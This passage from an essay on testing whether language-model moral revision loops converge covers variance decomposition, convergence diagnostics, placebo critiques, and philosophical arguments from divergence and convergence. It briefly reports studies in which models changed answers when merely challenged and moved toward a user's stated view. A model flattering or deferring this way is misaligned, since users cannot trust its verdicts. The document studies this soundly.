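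An interaction means that the effect of order depends on the start. If the two effects added up, runs that start from the truth and receive the critiques in the last order in the table would average 38 + 30 − 50 = 18. Suppose they average 28 instead. The interaction for this combination is then 10 points. The variance of these differences over all 24 combinations is 40, and repeats with the same start and order have a variance of 120.

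Some of the variation between averages is itself due to chance, because each combination has only ten runs. On average, noise adds 3/240 of its own variance to the start figure, 5/240 to the order figure and 15/240 to the interaction. (The numerators are 4 − 1, 6 − 1 and their product, and the denominator is the number of runs.) Subtracting these amounts gives:

| Source | Variance | Expected from noise | Corrected variance | Share of total |
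|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judgment | 80 | 1.5 | 78.5 | 20% |
| Order of critiques | 160 | 2.5 | 157.5 | 41% |
| Interaction | 40 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 8% |
| Repeat noise | 120 | – | 120 | 31% |

Order therefore matters about twice as much as the start in this example. With two repeats instead of ten, noise alone would produce an apparent interaction of 37.5, almost as large as the one in the table.

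Feng and colleagues demonstrated this error by giving a model identical prompts under different labels. With two repeats, the uncorrected calculation still attributed some of the disagreement to the prompt. The correction brought that estimate close to zero. In another test, the correction changed which of two models seemed more sensitive to wording. For bare verdicts, which have no meaningful average, their method replaces variance with the probability that two verdicts differ, and divides that probability among the sources in the same way.

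A small start effect is not evidence of convergence, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a larger one. The experimenter should decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. With 60 runs per start and a noise variance of 120, the difference between two starts has a standard error of 2 points. An observed difference of 1 point would then rule out a true difference of 5 by the usual standard, but an observed difference of 3 would not.

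The variance also doesn't show whether the end states form one cluster or several. A variance of 400 could come from one broad spread of scores around 50 or from two tight clusters at 30 and 70, so the experimenter has to look at the individual end states as well.

### The Gelman–Rubin statistic

Statisticians face a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate a distribution by moving through it in random steps. They need to know when a chain has forgotten its starting point. In 1992 Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed running several chains from widely separated starts and comparing the variation between them with the variation within them. A common form of their statistic is

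R̂ = √(1 + B/W),

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If all the chains explore the same distribution for long enough, their averages come together and R̂ approaches 1.

To apply this to moral revision, the experimenter can do one run from each starting judgment, keep the order of critiques fixed, and repeat the three critiques many times. The experimenter should record the score at the end of each full pass, since it may move up and down within a pass, and discard the early passes. Suppose W is 120. If the four runs average 62, 54, 46 and 38, B is 107 and R̂ is 1.37. If they average 51, 50, 50 and 49, R̂ is 1.003.

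Researchers often accept any Gelman-Rubin value below 1.1, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) does for parallel chains of model outputs. Vats and Knudson (2018) show in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* that this cutoff is far too lenient, because a value of 1.1 corresponds to only about five independent observations per chain.

A stricter threshold doesn't help if every run starts in the same basin. Vats and Knudson ran five chains on a distribution with two separate peaks, each containing half the probability. All five started at the same peak and took steps too small to reach the other. After 4,100 steps, R̂ fell below a threshold of about 1.0016, although no chain had reached the second peak. In the father's case, four differently worded versions of "tell him the truth" could pass the test in the same way.

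More starts reduce the risk of missing a basin. If a basin contains a fifth of all possible starting judgments, four random starts miss it 41% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring the risk below 5%. Choosing opposed starting judgments is more efficient, but it only finds basins that the experimenter has thought of.

Repeats from the same start make it possible to test short runs too. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, compare the averages of groups of chains that share a start but differ in their random choices. With ten chains per group, the noise in a group's average has only a tenth of the variance, while any effect of the start remains. If the experimenter records just the final score of each run, the expected value is about

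√(1 + 1/10 + start variance / noise variance).

Under one order of critiques, a start variance of 80 and a noise variance of 120 would give a value of 1.33. The baseline for comparison is 1.05, the value expected if the start had no effect. This version also fails when all the starts lie in one basin.

Both versions compare averages, which can be the same even when the runs differ. One run might stay at 50 while another alternates between 0 and 100. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) adds a comparison of how far scores lie from the median, which would detect this difference. For verdicts without scores, Deonovic and Smith's *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable* (2017) uses chi-squared tests to compare how often each category occurs.

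### An empty critique, a reversal and longer runs

A model may change its verdict because of what a critique says, or simply because someone has challenged it. Critiques that challenge the verdict without giving a reason measure the second effect. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, when asked "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. If a charge of dishonesty changes the verdict in half of the runs and an empty challenge does so almost as often, the content of the charge explains few of the changes.

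The empty critique should match the real one in length, tone and format, but it must not suggest another answer. Gupta and colleagues found that naming another answer in the challenge raised the share of replies that adopted it by 14 to 50 percentage points. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used such a placebo with small programming models that had failed a task. The models passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 hard tasks when they received information about their errors, and on 12 when they received a message of the same form without that information. The real information had no demonstrable advantage, though İşcan does not conclude that the two messages were equally good.

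Reversing the order of the critiques tests whether an order effect lasts. In the invented example, runs that receive the critiques in the order cruelty, wishes, dishonesty average 30. The experimenter then gives these runs the same critiques in the opposite order. If their average rises to about 70, the level for runs that had that order from the start, the latest pass determines the verdict. Repeating the original order should then bring the average back to about 30. If the average stays near 30 after the reversal, the first pass has had a lasting effect. A comparison group should receive the original order twice, because an additional pass might change the score regardless of order.

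Longer runs are needed to distinguish slow convergence from none. In the invented example, the gap between the highest and lowest start averages is 24 points after one pass. Suppose that in one loop each further pass removes a tenth of the gap, while in another the gap approaches 12 points and stays there:

| Further passes | Gap if it slowly disappears | Gap if it levels off at 12 |
|---|---|---|
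| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 12.0 |

With a standard error of 2 points, the experimenter could not distinguish these loops after five further passes, but could after twenty. The runs should last well beyond the loop's mixing time, which the experimenter usually doesn't know beforehand. Even long runs may not show whether they converge. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rephrased and translated sentences. Some chains settled into a small recurring set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended.

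### What it costs to reduce order effects

Giving the model all the critiques at once can remove much of the problem, as Tennant and colleagues found when they put reasons in a single message. But those critiques address only the model's first answer, and the revision may introduce a fault that would be found only in another round.

Randomising the order and averaging the results keeps the successive rounds, but requires more runs and can hide several equilibria behind one number. If three orders always end at 10 and the other three at 90, the average is 50, a position that no run reached or contained reasons for. Majority votes have a similar problem, because a judge that always picks the first answer produces a tie if it votes equally often in both orders. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy shifted by almost 10 points depending on whether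 ties counted as abstentions or were settled by a coin toss. Reporting how often each verdict occurs shows this disagreement, but doesn't give the user one overall recommendation.

Another method is to let the model reopen settled verdicts. The process may then never end, and people who relied on an earlier verdict can no longer count on it. Limiting the number of reopenings would end the process, but the final verdict could then depend on when the limit took effect.

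### What published experiments varied

Tennant and colleagues came closest to the crossed design. They combined every order of reasons with every version of the user's view, but did not set the model's own starting judgment, and their conversations had at most five turns. The table compares their experiment with four others that revised texts or trained models on their own output:

| Study | Starting point | Order | Judge or model | Repeats |
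|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | User's view only | Two orders of reasons | Four models | No |
| Drucker and Mahowald | One definition per concept | Not varied | One model or a mixture of three | Three chains per condition |
| Perez and colleagues | 20 texts | Not varied | Six models | Five chains per combination |
| Guo and colleagues | Two kinds of text | Not varied | Two evaluating models | Five seeds in one experiment |
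| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Not varied | Order of options, in tests only | Always the model itself | No |

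## What agreement or disagreement between runs would show

Suppose an experimenter runs the loop from many starting points and in many orders until the answers settle. If the runs end at different verdicts, critics of reflective equilibrium would say that the method justifies none of them. If the runs all end at the same verdict, the method's supporters may say that they have found the right answer. Each conclusion depends on a premise that more runs of the same loop can't establish.

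### The argument from divergence

The argument against a method whose users disagree goes like this:

1. A method justifies moral conclusions only if people who follow it carefully come to agree.
2. People who follow reflective equilibrium carefully can end in disagreement.
3. So reflective equilibrium does not justify the conclusions it leads to.

Freivogel traces the objection to Peter Singer's 1974 reply to Rawls. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath revived it in 2010, when they argued that reflective equilibrium is too weak as an account of justification.

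Singer, Richard Brandt, and Kelly and McGrath all support the second premise by pointing to start dependence, arguing that people begin with different judgments and that the method is too conservative to remove the differences. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who firmly judges that killing at random is morally required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the standard method would have to admit this as a considered judgment, because it screens judgments by how people form them, not by their content. Brandt also argued that nobody had given a reason to think that confidence in a moral judgment makes it credible.

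Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue from path dependence instead. The same person could reach different views because the arguments came in a different order, or because more than one revision was acceptable at some point. Rawls presented reflective equilibrium as a way to describe the moral outlook a person would have after considering every reasonable argument. McPherson concludes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015) that if the order of arguments affects the result, there may be no fact about what that outlook would be, only facts about what the person would believe after a particular sequence. Similarly, "what the model would conclude on reflection" may not refer to anything until someone specifies the critiques and their order.

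Path dependence is harder to excuse than dependence on the starting point. Two people who start from different considered judgments have different evidence, if such judgments count as evidence, so both can be justified even when one of them is wrong. Two runs that start from the same answer and receive the same critiques in different orders have no such difference in evidence to justify reaching different answers.

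There is good support for the second premise. Kelly and McGrath suggested that people might converge if they started only from judgments they were justified in holding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter take this to mean that all reasoners share a principle, a set of intuitions and an order of cases. Their simulated reasoners could still reach different results under those conditions, which shows that a shared start is not enough to guarantee convergence. Their reading of the suggestion is loose, though, since justified judgments might also rule out some of the choices that the simulated reasoners made at random.

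Designing path dependence out of the method tends to introduce other problems. McPherson, citing Bonevac, notes that formal rules for updating beliefs typically have other objectionable features if they are not path-dependent. For example, the critiques that multiply the odds give the same result in any order, but a repeated objection changes the odds again as if it were new.

### Pluralism, further revision, and compatible answers

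Pluralists reject the first premise. Catherine Elgin and Freivogel hold that several equilibria can each be justified, and Freivogel takes his simulations to support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following T. M. Scanlon, argues that this is not relativism, since judging two views equally well justified is no less objective than judging one better justified than the other.

Pluralism is most convincing when the difference between the answers matters little. The model might advise the daughter in one run to let her father talk about his wife, and in another to look at photographs with him. Some moral questions may also have several right answers because the answer depends on what other people do. Whether to address a patient by first name is partly a matter of custom, so two hospitals can settle it differently without either being wrong.

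However, pluralism about justification doesn't make incompatible verdicts both true. If there is a moral fact about whether the daughter may lie, and one run concludes that she may while another concludes that she may not, at least one run is mistaken. A pluralist who knows about both runs should therefore be less confident in each verdict. Pluralists and their critics also both need to set a limit on how much disagreement is tolerable. Freivogel points out that the critics have not said how much agreement would be enough.

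Scanlon and Folke Tersman make a different reply. They hold that careful people who learn that they disagree have a reason to keep revising, so an equilibrium that ignores a known disagreement is unfinished. Scanlon says we should look for the source of the disagreement by asking whether the other person started from different judgments, adjusted them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point we should ask whether we still think our own decision was better. He also denies that we must regard someone, such as the person who believes in random killing, as justified just because they searched for equilibrium conscientiously.

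An operator could follow this advice by giving each finished run the other's verdict, reasons and history, and letting both continue. If one run never considered what the father would have wanted, it may change its verdict for a good reason. If the runs differ only in which critique came last, each can reconsider the critiques together.

The reply has two weaknesses. If every disagreement counts as proof that someone stopped too early, the claim that careful inquirers agree becomes true by definition, and no evidence could support the second premise. The exchange may also produce agreement for poor reasons. Most of the models that Tennant and colleagues tested moved towards a view the user had stated, so one run might simply defer to the other's conclusion.

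In 1993 Tersman also distinguished views that merely differ from views that are incompatible, as Freivogel's test of compatibility does. Suppose one run produces the conclusion that the daughter must not say anything false, but nothing about photographs, while another produces a recommendation of photographs, but nothing about lying. These conclusions differ, but the daughter can follow both. The argument from divergence is much weaker if most of the disagreement is of this kind.

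Runs that are compatible in pairs can still contradict one another as a group. With the three propositions about meat from List's model, one run might accept only the principle about animal suffering, another only the conditional, and a third only the verdict that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible. Any two of these runs are compatible, so an experimenter who compared them only in pairs would miss the contradiction among all three.

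Defenders could also try to produce more agreement by restricting which judgments people may start from. This raises a problem that de Maagt discusses in *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017), where he notes that critics have long argued that reflective equilibrium either ends in relativism or is intuitionism in disguise. Results vary when people may start from any judgment, and although allowing only approved judgments may produce agreement, much of the justification then comes from the approval, which someone has to defend on other grounds. Developers face a similar choice. If a judge rejects every answer except one, all runs will agree, but the agreement will be evidence only of how the developers wrote the criteria.

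### The argument from convergence

The opposite argument starts from agreement:

1. Separate runs ended at the same verdict.
2. They would probably not have done so unless they were tracking a moral truth.
3. So they were probably tracking a moral truth.

If two strangers describe the same car leaving the scene, the best explanation is usually that they both saw it. This inference fails if they talked beforehand, because they would then have agreed whatever they saw. Runs of one language model are like witnesses who have talked, because they share weights, training data and usually a judge.

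Bayes' rule makes the second premise precise. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

P(agreement | runs track truth) / P(agreement | runs only share training data).

Suppose agreement between runs has probability 0.9 if the runs track a moral truth and 0.8 if they merely share training data. Observing agreement then multiplies the odds that the runs track truth by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, because agreement was nearly as likely under the other hypothesis. Someone who began at even odds should raise their probability that the runs track truth from 50% to 53%.

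With these numbers, disagreement is more informative than agreement. It has probability 0.1 if the runs track truth and 0.2 if they don't, so seeing it halves the odds that they do and lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. An experimenter who already expects the runs to agree learns little when they do. Disagreement would count against the runs as a guide to moral truth, but not against the existence of moral truth.

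In some loops, agreement between runs is no evidence that the result is correct. If the revision step is a contraction, all runs with the same judge and critiques end at the same state, whether or not that state is correct. Agreement then has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1. Once a mathematical proof shows that a loop must converge, seeing it converge adds no evidence. Agreement is also uninformative for chains of Bayesian learners that converge to their shared prior.

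More runs don't help much either. Suppose that training gives a model a lean towards one of two verdicts, that this lean is right 60% of the time, and that each run follows it 95% of the time. A single run is then right 59% of the time. Compare this with runs that are also right 59% of the time but make their errors independently. If we start at even odds and all the runs agree, the probability that their verdict is right is:

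| Number of agreeing runs | Independent errors | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Two runs reveal the model's lean almost for certain, and more runs can't show whether that lean is right. The lean is right only 60% of the time, so even after a thousand agreeing runs, the probability that the verdict is right would still be 60%. Someone who treated the runs as independent would be almost certain of a verdict that is wrong 40% of the time.

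Reflection may not remove shared errors. One example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds at roulette. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett observed in 1980 that some ordinary people are firmly inclined to endorse such inferences. McPherson argues that the fallacy could survive into wide reflective equilibrium, because even a compelling argument against it may not persuade them. A group of such people could reflect carefully and agree completely, yet all be wrong.

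Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that two reasoners may reach the same equilibrium because they made similar choices along the way, not because of anything about the subject. Copies of one model given the same prompts will tend to make similar choices, so their runs may agree for this reason too.

### Making the runs more independent

Agreement multiplies the odds that the runs track truth by a larger factor if it would be less likely without a truth to track. Suppose the experimenter uses several models with different training and different judges, so that the probability of agreement is 0.6 if the runs track truth and 0.2 if they don't. Agreement is now less likely in both cases, but it would triple the odds, raising the probability that the runs track truth from 50% to 75%.

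Varying the starting judgment is the easiest change, and it rules out the possibility that the runs agree because they began in the same place. The runs would still share a judge and training data. Using judges with different criteria rules out the possibility that the runs agree because they were judged by the same criteria. Using models from different developers would help more, but developers train on much of the same public writing, and some models are trained on the output of others. Models from different developers may therefore have nearly the same leanings.

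The experimenter can also look for questions on which the verdict differs from the shared lean. Suppose the models' training text mostly approves of white lies to people with dementia. If runs on several models agree that the daughter should avoid them, the text is a poor explanation for the agreement. The agreement may still have another shared cause, such as later training in honesty, which the experimenter also has to rule out. The experimenter should write down the expected lean before the runs begin, because it is easy to find an explanation for any verdict afterwards.

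Factual questions with popular wrong answers could give a rough estimate of how often runs agree on the same false answer. For example, ten runs might all make the same mistake on a question about the gambler's fallacy. If this happened on most such questions, agreement on moral questions would deserve little weight, even though the estimate may not carry over to morality, where nobody has an answer key.

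Keeping runs independent conflicts with the advice of Scanlon and Tersman. Runs that read one another's reasons may correct mistakes, but any agreement they then reach is no longer independent. An experimenter who wants both independence and correction should record each run's verdict before the runs exchange reasons and again afterwards. The earlier verdicts can serve as evidence of convergence, and the later ones as the best answer the runs could reach together.

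### Reflection without practical limits

Reflection might converge if it went on long enough and considered everything, but actual runs are short, and their users forget, tire or run out of money. Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" both for a temporary fit between judgments and principles and for the state a person would reach after considering every argument. One more argument might move a loop out of the temporary fit, so evidence about that fit is not evidence about the state reached after considering every argument.

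Convergence is central to Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same thing for the same circumstances. If they would not, there would be no moral truths of the kind Smith has in mind, so convergence is a condition of moral truth as well as a sign of it. He found some encouragement in how moral argument tends to bring people into agreement.

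David Sobel replied, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), that Smith had not given good reason to expect such convergence. If being rational mainly means being informed and coherent, someone who cares most about honesty and someone who cares most about preventing distress can both learn every relevant fact, remove every contradiction, and still care most about different things. To show that one of them is irrational, Smith would need a further requirement of reason, and the two may disagree about that as well. The objection about witnesses also applies to the agreement that moral argument produces, because people who argue with one another usually share a language and much of a culture.

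Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He did not assume that these wishes would converge, and asked that the AI act where they do. He used "spread" for an extrapolation that is unpredictable and could come out in several ways, like a loop with random steps that has only a stationary distribution. He used "muddle" for a wish that is inconsistent or undermines itself, such as a person wanting a banana tomorrow only if they don't get one. This resembles the model that overcorrects by moving from x to 1 − x, because giving the answer changes it.

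Spread and muddle need different responses. If a wish has a large spread, running the extrapolation again may give another result, so an AI that acted on a single run would be acting partly on chance. If a wish is muddled, every run may give the same result, that the person has no settled wish. Reflection may also never end. Someone who returns to old arguments after hearing new ones might keep moving among several basins and never reach an equilibrium to extrapolate to. Nobody has shown that human moral judgments are free of this problem.

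In 1995, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each raised the problem of order for theories that say something is good for you if a fully informed version of yourself would want it for you. Suppose the daughter is deciding whether to care for her father at home or move him to a nursing home. Her fully informed self would have to know what it is like to live through both futures. If she lives through three years of care at home first, the nursing home may come as a relief. If she starts with the nursing home, she may find care at home more meaningful, or more exhausting. The order of the experiences can therefore change what she prefers. Wiping her memory between the two lives would remove the effect, but she would then need some other way to compare them.

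Asking the ideal self which idealisation to use is circular, because we would first need to choose an idealisation to find out who that self is. Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). People could extend their reflection in many ways, with different information, companions and changes to their own minds, and the results may conflict. Unless the results converge, he argues, idealisation can't give a person a single authoritative standard of value, and at some point they may have to choose what to care about instead of discovering it.

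In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it, even in a future with much more opportunity for reflection. Small differences in people's starting points or ways of reflecting could lead to large differences later. Even if people did agree on the right view, they might not want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore place more hope in bargaining among people who continue to disagree.

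Even if ideal reflection did converge, a short loop that imitates it might not end up near the same point. McPherson compares this to chess. A player without limits could play perfectly by considering every possible continuation, but an average player who tried to copy this would play worse than usual. So an operator can't defend the result of four rounds of revision by arguing that infinitely many rounds would lead to the truth.

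### What to do with several equilibria

Suppose that of 100 runs on the father's case, 60 end at "let him talk about her", 30 at "say she is out" and 10 at "tell him the truth". This split doesn't settle what the daughter should say.

One option is to favour the equilibrium that the daughter's own starting judgment leads to. Elgin holds that commitments which are tenable at the start have a presumption in their favour, so a person needs a reason to give them up. If the daughter starts with the conviction that lying is wrong, an AI that helps her think it through can report where that conviction leads after criticism. She could then at least recognise the answer as her own. The main objection is that someone who starts with a prejudice ends up with a more coherent version of it. This option also doesn't determine which equilibrium to favour if one starting judgment leads to several. When the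 AI has to act on its own judgment, its starting judgment may be just the first answer it happened to sample.

Another option is to keep only what all the end states share. Rawls's overlapping consensus works this way, and Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar restriction. In the father's case, every run might agree that the daughter shouldn't scold her father for forgetting, which is sound advice but doesn't answer her question. The more runs we include, the less they share, and one strange run can leave them with nothing in common. In Freivogel's simulations, the end states from all possible starts would have no sentence in common. Leaving out the strange runs requires a standard for what counts as strange. Runs that agree on a verdict for different reasons may also disagree on the next case.

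An AI could instead report the whole set. Freivogel proposes stating each equilibrium with the starting commitments, available arguments and weights that led to it. For an AI system, the report would name the starting answers, the critiques and their order, and the judge. This is the most honest option, and it would show the daughter that a confident answer could easily have been different. But she has to say something when her father asks again this afternoon, and a list of three answers leaves the decision to her. She may also read "60 of 100 runs" as a 60% chance that the advice is right. The figure depends on which starting answers the experimenter chose, and more runs starting from the white lie might have made "say she is out" the most common result.

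Finally, the AI could choose among the equilibria by a further standard. As Brophy describes it, the usual defence of reflective equilibrium is roughly that we can compare rival equilibria by explanatory power, scope, empirical fit and simplicity, as scientists compare theories. The AI could then discard an equilibrium that is clearly wrong about the facts, such as one that assumes people with dementia feel no distress at bad news. The comparison with science is weaker for equilibria that agree on all the facts and differ only on how much honesty matters. Observations can't decide between those, and "never deceive anyone" may be the simpler rule but cruel to the father.

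The standards can also conflict, and the choice between finished runs may then depend on how someone weighs each one, as in Freivogel's trolley example. An operator who trusts one weighting enough to choose by it could have given it to the judge at the start. More runs might then have agreed, but only because they shared a standard.
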